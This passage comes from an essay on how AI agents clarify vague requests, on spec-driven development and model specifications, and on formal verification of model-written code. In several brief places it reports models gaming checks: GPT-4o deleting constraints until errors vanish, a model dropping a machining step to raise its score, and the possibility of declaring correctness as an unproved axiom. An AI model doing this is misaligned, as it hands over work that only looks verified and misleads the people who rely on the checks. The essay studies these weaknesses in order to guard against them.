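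In a smaller test based on 100 parts, people wrote the vague descriptions and answered the questions. ProCAD failed to produce a valid part 12.2% of the time, the same rate as when Claude asked the questions, though ProCAD's mean error was much lower (1.28 against 9.72). These people had the complete description and a picture, so they could look up every answer, whereas a customer who wants a pocket for a sensor may not know what corner radius to ask for. ProCAD also looks for missing dimensions but not missing purposes, so it would probably accept a fully dimensioned pocket with square corners that no milling cutter can make.

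### Asking a client about software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance website Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements. The agent decides when to stop asking, then builds the software without further help. The agent passes only if its software passes every acceptance test.

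| Model | No questions | After asking | Given all the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate after asking, 67%, and met 88.5% of the individual requirements. With about five requirements per task, it would have passed about 0.885⁵ ≈ 54% of tasks if failures were independent, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

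The agents could ask unlimited questions but stopped early. In a typical conversation, they obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Computing for the agent cost an average of $0.10 per task with Luna and $5.39 with Astra, not counting the time a real client would spend answering.

When Luna and Flash could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, their pass rates fell to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

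This doesn't show that every question belongs at the start. The simulated client had a complete, fixed list of requirements from the beginning, whereas Parnas and Clements expected real customers to discover some of theirs along the way. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

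### Which gaps deserve a question

An agent that asked about every gap would leave the person with as much work as writing a full specification. A question is worth asking if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the time it takes. Let q be the chance that the model would guess wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess, a the chance that the person can give the right answer, and c the cost of the question. Then the model should ask when

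q × a × L > c.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of picking the wrong Region, the shop owner has a 90% chance of knowing the right one (a = 0.9), and moving the files later would take 480 minutes (L = 480). Asking the owner saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 480 ≈ 86 minutes on average and takes perhaps two. If the owner doesn't care about the random characters at the end of the bucket's name, L is zero and the model shouldn't ask about them. If the owner has never heard of encryption keys, a is close to zero, and a question about them should go to an engineer.

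The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. A model may underestimate its chance of being wrong, since ten attempts can all contain the same misreading. Estimating L requires knowing which choices are hard to reverse.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to estimate both how useful information is to a coding agent and how well people can supply it. They had GPT-5 remove details from software bug reports, which lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to help the agent most, though the estimates overlapped too much for a firm ranking. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. People can usually say which version of Python they use, but few could explain the internal order in which a program processes a request.

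They then trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable, and tested it on 250 reports.

| Information given to the coding agent | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| With answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| With answers to the small model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

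The results from the two sets of questions differ by only three bugs, so the small model's advantage is that it asked fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than when the model asked no questions.

Their definition of answerability works for bugs because the facts already exist. It would be less suitable for the invoice store, because if nobody has decided who may read the invoices, no document contains the answer, and this kind of training would discourage the model from asking.

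### A language with fewer choices

An expert can avoid answering the same question on every job by building the answer into a domain-specific language, a small language for describing one kind of thing, such as SQL for database queries. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends using a language model to help design such a language and then to translate English requests into it. The model suggests and criticises ideas during the design, but a person tries them on real cases and makes the decisions.

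The article's main example is Tickloom, a framework for testing groups of servers that store copies of the same data. Suppose the servers always keep the value with the latest timestamp. Bob writes "B" through a server whose clock reads 2,000, then Alice writes "A" through one whose clock reads 1,000. A reader gets "B", even though Alice wrote last. Testing this in ordinary Java involves dozens of incidental choices, such as how to encode the text and when to advance the simulated time. Tickloom's language has words for servers, clients, clocks, reads and writes, and the framework handles the incidental choices. If a model puts the steps in an impossible order, the program won't compile, and the model can use the error message to correct the order.

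Engineers could design a similar language for storage, in which the whole request might be:

```
store invoices
  location  EU
  readers   accountants
  keep_for  10 years
```

A conventional program would turn this into Terraform, always adding versioning, a lock and a block on public access. The engineers would make those choices once, and the language would provide no way to request a public bucket. It would require a retention period, just as Terraform requires a value for a variable with no default, but it couldn't check whether the period was right.

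The article also recommends keeping the text in the domain-specific language, rather than the English prompt, as the source of truth. Someone can then change the retention period later by editing one line, without the risk that the model generates a different location. The main drawback is the work of designing and maintaining the language, which is worthwhile only if the subject is narrow and, presumably, the job recurs. The article's evidence is its author's experience, with no measurements.

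In *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of AIDL, their language for describing flat CAD drawings. A language model states how shapes relate to each other, and a constraint solver calculates their positions. For the bracket, the model could state that the holes are level and that each is the same distance from its end of the bracket. AIDL accepts both "perpendicular" and "orthogonal", because a model might use either word. It also forbids references to edges that appear when one shape cuts into another, which avoids the kind of broken reference that turned FreeCAD's third block sideways.

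Jones and colleagues had GPT-4o draw 36 objects ten times each, in AIDL and in OpenSCAD, an established language without constraints. The model produced a valid program in 64% of attempts with AIDL and 79% with OpenSCAD, which was in its training data. AIDL's advantage was in editing. When the researchers asked the model to raise a lighthouse's light, the tower became taller in the AIDL version, but in the OpenSCAD version the light moved up and separated from the building.

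Stating relations also gave the model more ways to fail. A version of AIDL without constraints produced valid programs 94% of the time. When GPT-4o got an error message, it usually deleted constraints or parts of the drawing until the error went away, and nothing in the system restored them. The final drawing was valid but had lost some of its design intent, much as *MillBill*'s model improved its score by leaving out the removal of sharp edges. Comparing the final program with the first attempt would at least show the person which relations the model had deleted.

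### Writing the specification first

Many programmers now use spec-driven development for work too varied to justify a dedicated language. A person and an agent agree on a specification before the agent writes the code. In GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, they work through a series of documents, typically a specification, a design or plan, and a list of tasks.

Maple (2025), in *Why Code Alone Isn’t Enough*, makes a more ambitious case for Tessl, which sells tools for this kind of work. Programmers normally change the code and let the requirements document go out of date. Maple wants them to edit only the specification and have a model regenerate the code, tests and documentation from it. The model could also use the specification to produce a version in another programming language, or to fix a security flaw without changing the intended behaviour. Maple acknowledges that nobody has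 settled how to validate a specification.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how the method is used outside the vendors' own projects. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools, and examined 266 active public code repositories. Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't rule out better models as the cause. One team reported on Reddit that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't show that the code was any better.

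Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways the specification and the code can differ. The agent can depart from the specification, for example by setting the shop to keep invoices for one year when the specification requires six. The specification can also go out of date, for example if an engineer later changes the code to ten years because the shop has started selling abroad. An automatic comparison would report a mismatch in both cases, but a person has to know which number is right.

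Teams also differ in whether they try to keep the specification and the code in agreement. Some update the specification, some add a new one for each change, and others throw it away once the code works. Descriptions of a tool's approach can conflict. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) states that Kiro's specifications are deleted after a feature ships, while Agarwal and colleagues describe Kiro as keeping one current specification per feature.

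Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications included implementation detail, although the makers of Spec Kit and a similar tool, OpenSpec, advise leaving it for later. Some interviewees had good reasons to include it, such as needing to state a company's internal rules that the agent couldn't have guessed. Other details, such as function names, go out of date whenever someone reorganises the code.

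An agent may also write a specification that doesn't fit the existing program. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added automatic checks of the existing code at each stage. A language model rated the quality of the results only 0.15 points higher on average, on a five-point scale, when these checks were used.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a case study by Abenhaim that shows how much checking a specification can support. An agent working on a 717,725-line program refined its specification against the code 14 times, then checked the new code against the finished specification 17 times. The process fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. But this was one project, and the total doesn't show how many of them ordinary tests would have caught.

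These checks help only if the specification is right. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partially or had other agents review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. For example, the invoice store could pass every test with a one-year retention period if the agent mistakenly wrote "one year" in the specification and nobody noticed.

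Several interviewees said that working on a specification with an agent helped them realise what they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues think this may account for much of the benefit. They propose testing this by having people write a specification, then giving it to the agent in some cases and withholding it in others. If the results are similar, writing the specification matters more than giving it to the agent.

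### Leaving the choice to the model

Some requests are too small to justify a specification, and sometimes nobody is available to answer questions. In either case, the model has to use its judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is a high-level specification for these situations. It has to guide choices in conversations its writers will never see.

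In the February 2025 version of its document, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI instructed the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions as appropriate.

OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which requires more than following instructions literally. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules.

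Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that ChatGPT should use judgement when it doesn't fully understand what people want. In one example, a user who said earlier that they wanted predictable hours asks for help comparing job offers. ChatGPT may assume that they still want predictable hours if it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

Having the model report its choices is a sensible compromise between asking and guessing. A model that set up the invoice store could report that it chose Frankfurt because the shop's other buckets are there. The owner could object but wouldn't have to reply. This works only if the owner reads the message before the shop fills the bucket, because the bucket can't be moved to another region.

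In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Thezvi also notes that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects. This gives users more freedom but relies on them to understand which side effects they are accepting.

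In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and conflicts in an earlier version of the Model Spec. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, so following the instruction conflicts with giving the board sound advice. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

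Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's document. When the five give very different answers, at least one should usually be acceptable, so if all five fail, the rules may contradict each other. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, compared with 5.1% of those on which OpenAI's models disagreed most. Some of these failures may reflect the models' errors rather than contradictions in the rules, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

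The judges also disagreed, partly because they interpreted the document's principles differently. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Relying more on judgement could remove some conflicts between detailed rules, but it could also make differences of interpretation more common. Zhang and colleagues' results can't settle this because they predate the revision.

Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, and CNA reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised version.

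### Harder decisions with less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to people, including taking over when something goes wrong. Because the machine does the routine work, people get less practice for taking over. A machinist whose software plans every simple part may plan only the awkward ones, and a new engineer may have to approve an agent's storage settings without ever having set up a bucket by hand.

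Agarwal and colleagues see the same problem in spec-driven development, where people must resolve mismatches between specifications and code that they had little part in writing. The amount they have to read makes this harder. One interviewee, whose agents made a thousand lines of changes at once, admitted, "I'm not reading it".

An O'Reilly essay argues that reviewing generated code soon takes up all the time the model saved. It recommends that people focus on specifying what they want and verifying the result. This is good advice, because reading more code won't reveal what the customer needed.

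Reviewing may also involve less thought than doing the work. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* argues that writing code forces a programmer to make design decisions, while reviewing it rarely does. This fits the small study of banking programs, in which an approved specification raised reviewers' confidence more than their success.

People may do better if they commit to what they expect before they see the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when they must act before accepting its output. Most of their interviewees who set or checked acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a challenge. They may have worked in better-organised teams, but the approach takes little effort to try. For example, before opening a Terraform plan, an engineer could write down which resources it should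 change and that it should delete nothing.

For the invoice store, an accountant could write that nobody may delete an invoice dated 3 March 2026 before March 2036. Writing this rule takes a minute and requires no knowledge of AWS. An engineer can turn the rule into a test, and the accountant never has to read the configuration file.

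## Checking results against a formal specification

An engineer could test the accountant's rule by trying to delete one invoice early, but the test would cover only that invoice and that way of deleting it. If someone states the rule as a formal specification, a proof can show that a program obeys it in every case. CompCert's developers wrote such a proof for a compiler. These proofs have usually taken experts years (Metz, *Cyber Defence*), but language models can now write many of them.

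### How a checker makes up for an unreliable model

The language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (the current name of Coq), checks the proof. Its kernel, a small program that applies basic rules of logic, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

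If 5% of a model's attempts at a proof are valid and the attempts are independent, the model needs 20 attempts on average to produce a valid proof. The failed attempts use computing time, but they don't cause the checker to accept a faulty program.

Nobody has to read the proof either, because a program can check it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and Lean's checker accepted it. Lean has had bugs, but its kernel has been implemented in several programming languages, and two implementations are unlikely to share the same bug.

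Someone still has to read the statement that the model proved and look for axioms, which the Ethereum Foundation describes as propositions that Lean's kernel accepts without proof. A model that couldn't prove a program correct could instead declare its correctness as an axiom.

### An empty list is in order

Livshits's test for a sorting function checked only that the output was in order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. A proof against the same specification wouldn't catch the error either. An empty list contains no number larger than the next one, so the kernel would correctly accept a proof that the function meets its specification.

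The table tries three specifications on possible outputs for the list 7, 3, 7.

| Output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, and a permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 7 (correct) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Empty list | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 3, 7 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 3, 3, 7 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 7, 3, 7 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

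The middle specification requires only that the same values occur, so it doesn't notice a missing 7. In a permutation, every number occurs as many times in the output as in the input. If a is the input and b is the output, the full specification is

bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair, and count(v, b) = count(v, a) for every number v.

A program could satisfy this specification by starting with an empty list and inserting each number in front of the first one that is at least as large. The proof shows that, after every step, the new list is in order and contains exactly the numbers inserted so far. This is true of the empty list. If it is true before the program inserts x, it is still true afterwards, because everything in front of x is smaller, everything behind it is at least as large, and the program has added only x. By induction, this holds for lists of every length, which no set of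 tests could establish.

A specification for sorting a list of numbers allows only one output but leaves the method open. A program could try every order until it found the right one. Twenty different numbers have 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. If the items are invoices sorted by date, the specification also leaves open the order of two invoices from the same day.

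### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published proofs by Claude about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

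A fuzz test passes each input to a library through a short piece of code called an entry point. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. The choice of properties therefore followed from the libraries' existing tests rather than from a new description of what each library should do.

The proofs cover 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they concern whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The guarantee has these bounds:

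- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.
- The program has a single thread and is statically linked, meaning that one file contains all the library code it needs.

Within those bounds, the guarantee covers every input. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. One bug Claude found in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the fixed code. Rocq checked the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

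These guarantees are useful because attackers often exploit memory errors. But "exits normally" has the same weakness as "in order". An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy it. The no-crash proof also can't show that a repair preserved the library's other behaviour, so developers still need their ordinary tests.

Claude's proofs are about the compiled machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But a proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't cover the x86 version, which has different instructions. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model but much more widely used. Leip's team has published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running an x86 program of this kind from start to finish.

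### A specification the user can read

A no-crash property suits almost any program, but most requests need a specification of their own. The person making the request may not be able to read one. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, tried to solve this problem for Ansible, a tool that configures computers by following text files called playbooks. In their design, a system called Astrogator works with the user in three steps:

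1. The user's English request becomes a formal query, written in a small language that reads much like English. The user confirms that it matches their intent.
2. A language model writes a playbook from the English request. Astrogator calculates which changes the query and the playbook would make from different starting states, and checks that the playbook makes every change in the query.
3. Astrogator lists what else the playbook does or assumes, such as making a particular user the owner of a file. The user decides whether these choices are acceptable.

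For a request to move a file, the query might be `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The word "remote" means that both locations are on the computer being configured, not on the controller, which runs Ansible.

The query language also spares the user some expert decisions. Someone who wants the Python package numpy can write "install numpy". On Debian, the package is called `python3-numpy`, and Astrogator looks up that name in a hand-written knowledge base.

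To test the second step, Councilman and colleagues had six models write ten playbooks for each of 21 tasks. They ran the playbooks on virtual machines to see which worked, then compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts.

| Playbooks | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct | 277 (83%) | 57 |
| 926 incorrect | 70 | 856 (92%) |

Only 27% of all playbooks were correct, compared with 80% of those Astrogator accepted. Five of the six models were small and open, and a current model would probably do much better. If 90% of the playbooks had been correct and Astrogator's error rates had stayed the same, about 99% of the accepted ones would have been correct.

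Of the 70 incorrect playbooks that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from one task, which was to copy a file within the remote computer. All 60 attempts at this task were incorrect. The accepted playbooks copied a file from the controller instead, which gives the right result only if the controller has a file with the same contents. Astrogator listed this assumption, but the evaluation accepted every playbook that passed the second step, regardless of the assumptions listed. A user who read the list could have rejected these playbooks.

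Seven other playbooks did too much. Some overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and others restarted the computer whether or not it needed a restart. Astrogator counted these extra actions as permitted.

When Astrogator rejected a correct playbook, it was usually because its knowledge base contained only one of the right answers. For example, it required the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well.

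Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries by hand and didn't test whether people with no programming experience could spot a wrong one. The results therefore provide good evidence for the automatic check but little about the steps that depend on the user.

### Proving that a cutter misses the clamps

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for machining. A language model writes G-code, and a checker tries to prove that the cutter won't hit anything it shouldn't. If the proof fails, the checker sends the model the line number and the coordinates of the collision, and the model tries again.

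The checker uses separation logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs that use separate parts of memory. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (2026) adapts it to machine tools by dividing the workspace into small cubes and treating each one like a memory address. A cube may contain the tool, the stock (the block of metal), the environment (clamps, other fixtures and the machine's enclosure) or nothing.

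For each move, the checker finds the set V of cubes that the tool might pass through. It places the tool's shape at every point on the path, then enlarges the result by a safety margin ε in every direction. If E is the environment and K is the remaining stock, the rules are

V ∩ (E ∪ K) = ∅ for a rapid move (G0), and

V ∩ E = ∅ for a straight cutting move (G1).

The first rule forbids collisions with fixtures or uncut metal. The second allows the tool to cut the stock but not to touch a fixture.

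In the bracket's G-code, a 6 mm cutter moves from X33 to X67, so its edges reach X30 and X70. The checker adds a 2 mm margin on each side, so the space from X28 to X72 must be clear. If a clamp on the plate begins at X71, the checker rejects the move, even though an accurate machine would miss the clamp by 1 mm. The model can't fix this by choosing another route, because the pocket has to extend to X70. The machinist has to move the clamp or justify a smaller margin.

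The guarantee holds only if the fixtures stay still and match the CAD model from which the checker takes their positions. The margin must also be larger than the combined effect of the cutter bending and the machine straying from its programmed path. Lee defines the tool's volume as that of the cutter, so someone would have to add the wider holder to detect the kind of collision that *MillBill* checks for.

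The checker also doesn't distinguish metal that should be removed from metal that should stay, so G-code that milled away the entire bracket would pass if it avoided the clamps. A workshop would still need a simulation that compares the result with the design.

Lee shows software extracting dimensions from a standard CAD model but reports no tests on real cutting, leaving experiments and comparisons with commercial simulators to future work. The paper therefore does not measure how often a language model would correct its G-code after a failed proof.

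### What a checked proof leaves open

A correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification, S. By Zave and Jackson's condition, the customer gets what they require only if the assumptions about the world also hold and S is strong enough. Keles recommends naming the properties that were verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

Some assumptions are easy to find. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from Python's main interpreter into Lean and prove facts about them. One function counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, which contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, it returns 4. Every proof about this function assumes that the step isn't zero. Anyone who uses the result can read that condition and make sure the rest of the program enforces it.

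The Lean copy might also differ from the original, and a proof about the copy can't rule that out. Andrews and Zhang therefore had each copy tested against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it.

A proof can also rely on assumptions about software it doesn't mention. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a data-compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found a memory error called a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software the program needs to run. The theorem was still valid, but it didn't cover the runtime.

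The compression theorem also shows how a specification can leave out a program's purpose. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, because decompression would return the original. Anyone who wants smaller files has to require that separately and decide which kinds of file should shrink, because no compressor can shrink every possible file.

People may not be able to state what they want from some software as a theorem. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify much of what an engine must do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat.

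### Can models write the specification too?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs now take less work, which has moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and assumptions. A language model could write the specification too, but a proof assistant's kernel can't check whether the specification matches the request. As in spec-driven development, a single misreading of the request could end up in both the specification and the program.

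Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a test of a related skill, finding logic bugs. In a logic bug, a program breaks a rule that its developers may never have written down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite. In one method, it wrote an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for places where the proof failed. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. When it reviewed the code instead, it found 11 without being given the rule and 20 with it.

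The researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, so by supplying that rule they also told the model where to look. The improvement is probably larger than a developer would get by writing down every rule they could think of. Still, stating the rule made a large difference even though the model had the complete source code in both cases.

*VeriBench* (2026) gives agents 884 tasks in which they turn Python programs into Lean specifications and proofs. The score is the geometric mean of several marks, including whether the Lean file compiles, whether the proofs are complete and whether the theorems are equivalent to the expected ones. One low mark reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, so marks of 1, 1 and 0.1 would give 0.46 instead of 0.7. This prevents an agent from scoring well by proving something trivial.

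Both experiments start from code, which contains far more detail than an everyday request, so they don't measure how often a model would correctly formalise a request such as "a private place to store customer invoices". Starting from code can also turn bugs into requirements. If a Python sorting function loses duplicates, an accurate specification of that function will require the duplicates to disappear.

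Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* started from a research paper about a cryptographic protocol. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 helped write the definitions and theorem statements, then wrote the proofs largely on their own under human supervision. The supervisors could compare the statements against a precise paper, which a shop owner would not have.

People who can't read Lean can still judge examples of what a specification allows. A model could show the accountant that the specification it wrote lets someone delete a March 2026 invoice in April 2032, and the accountant would object.
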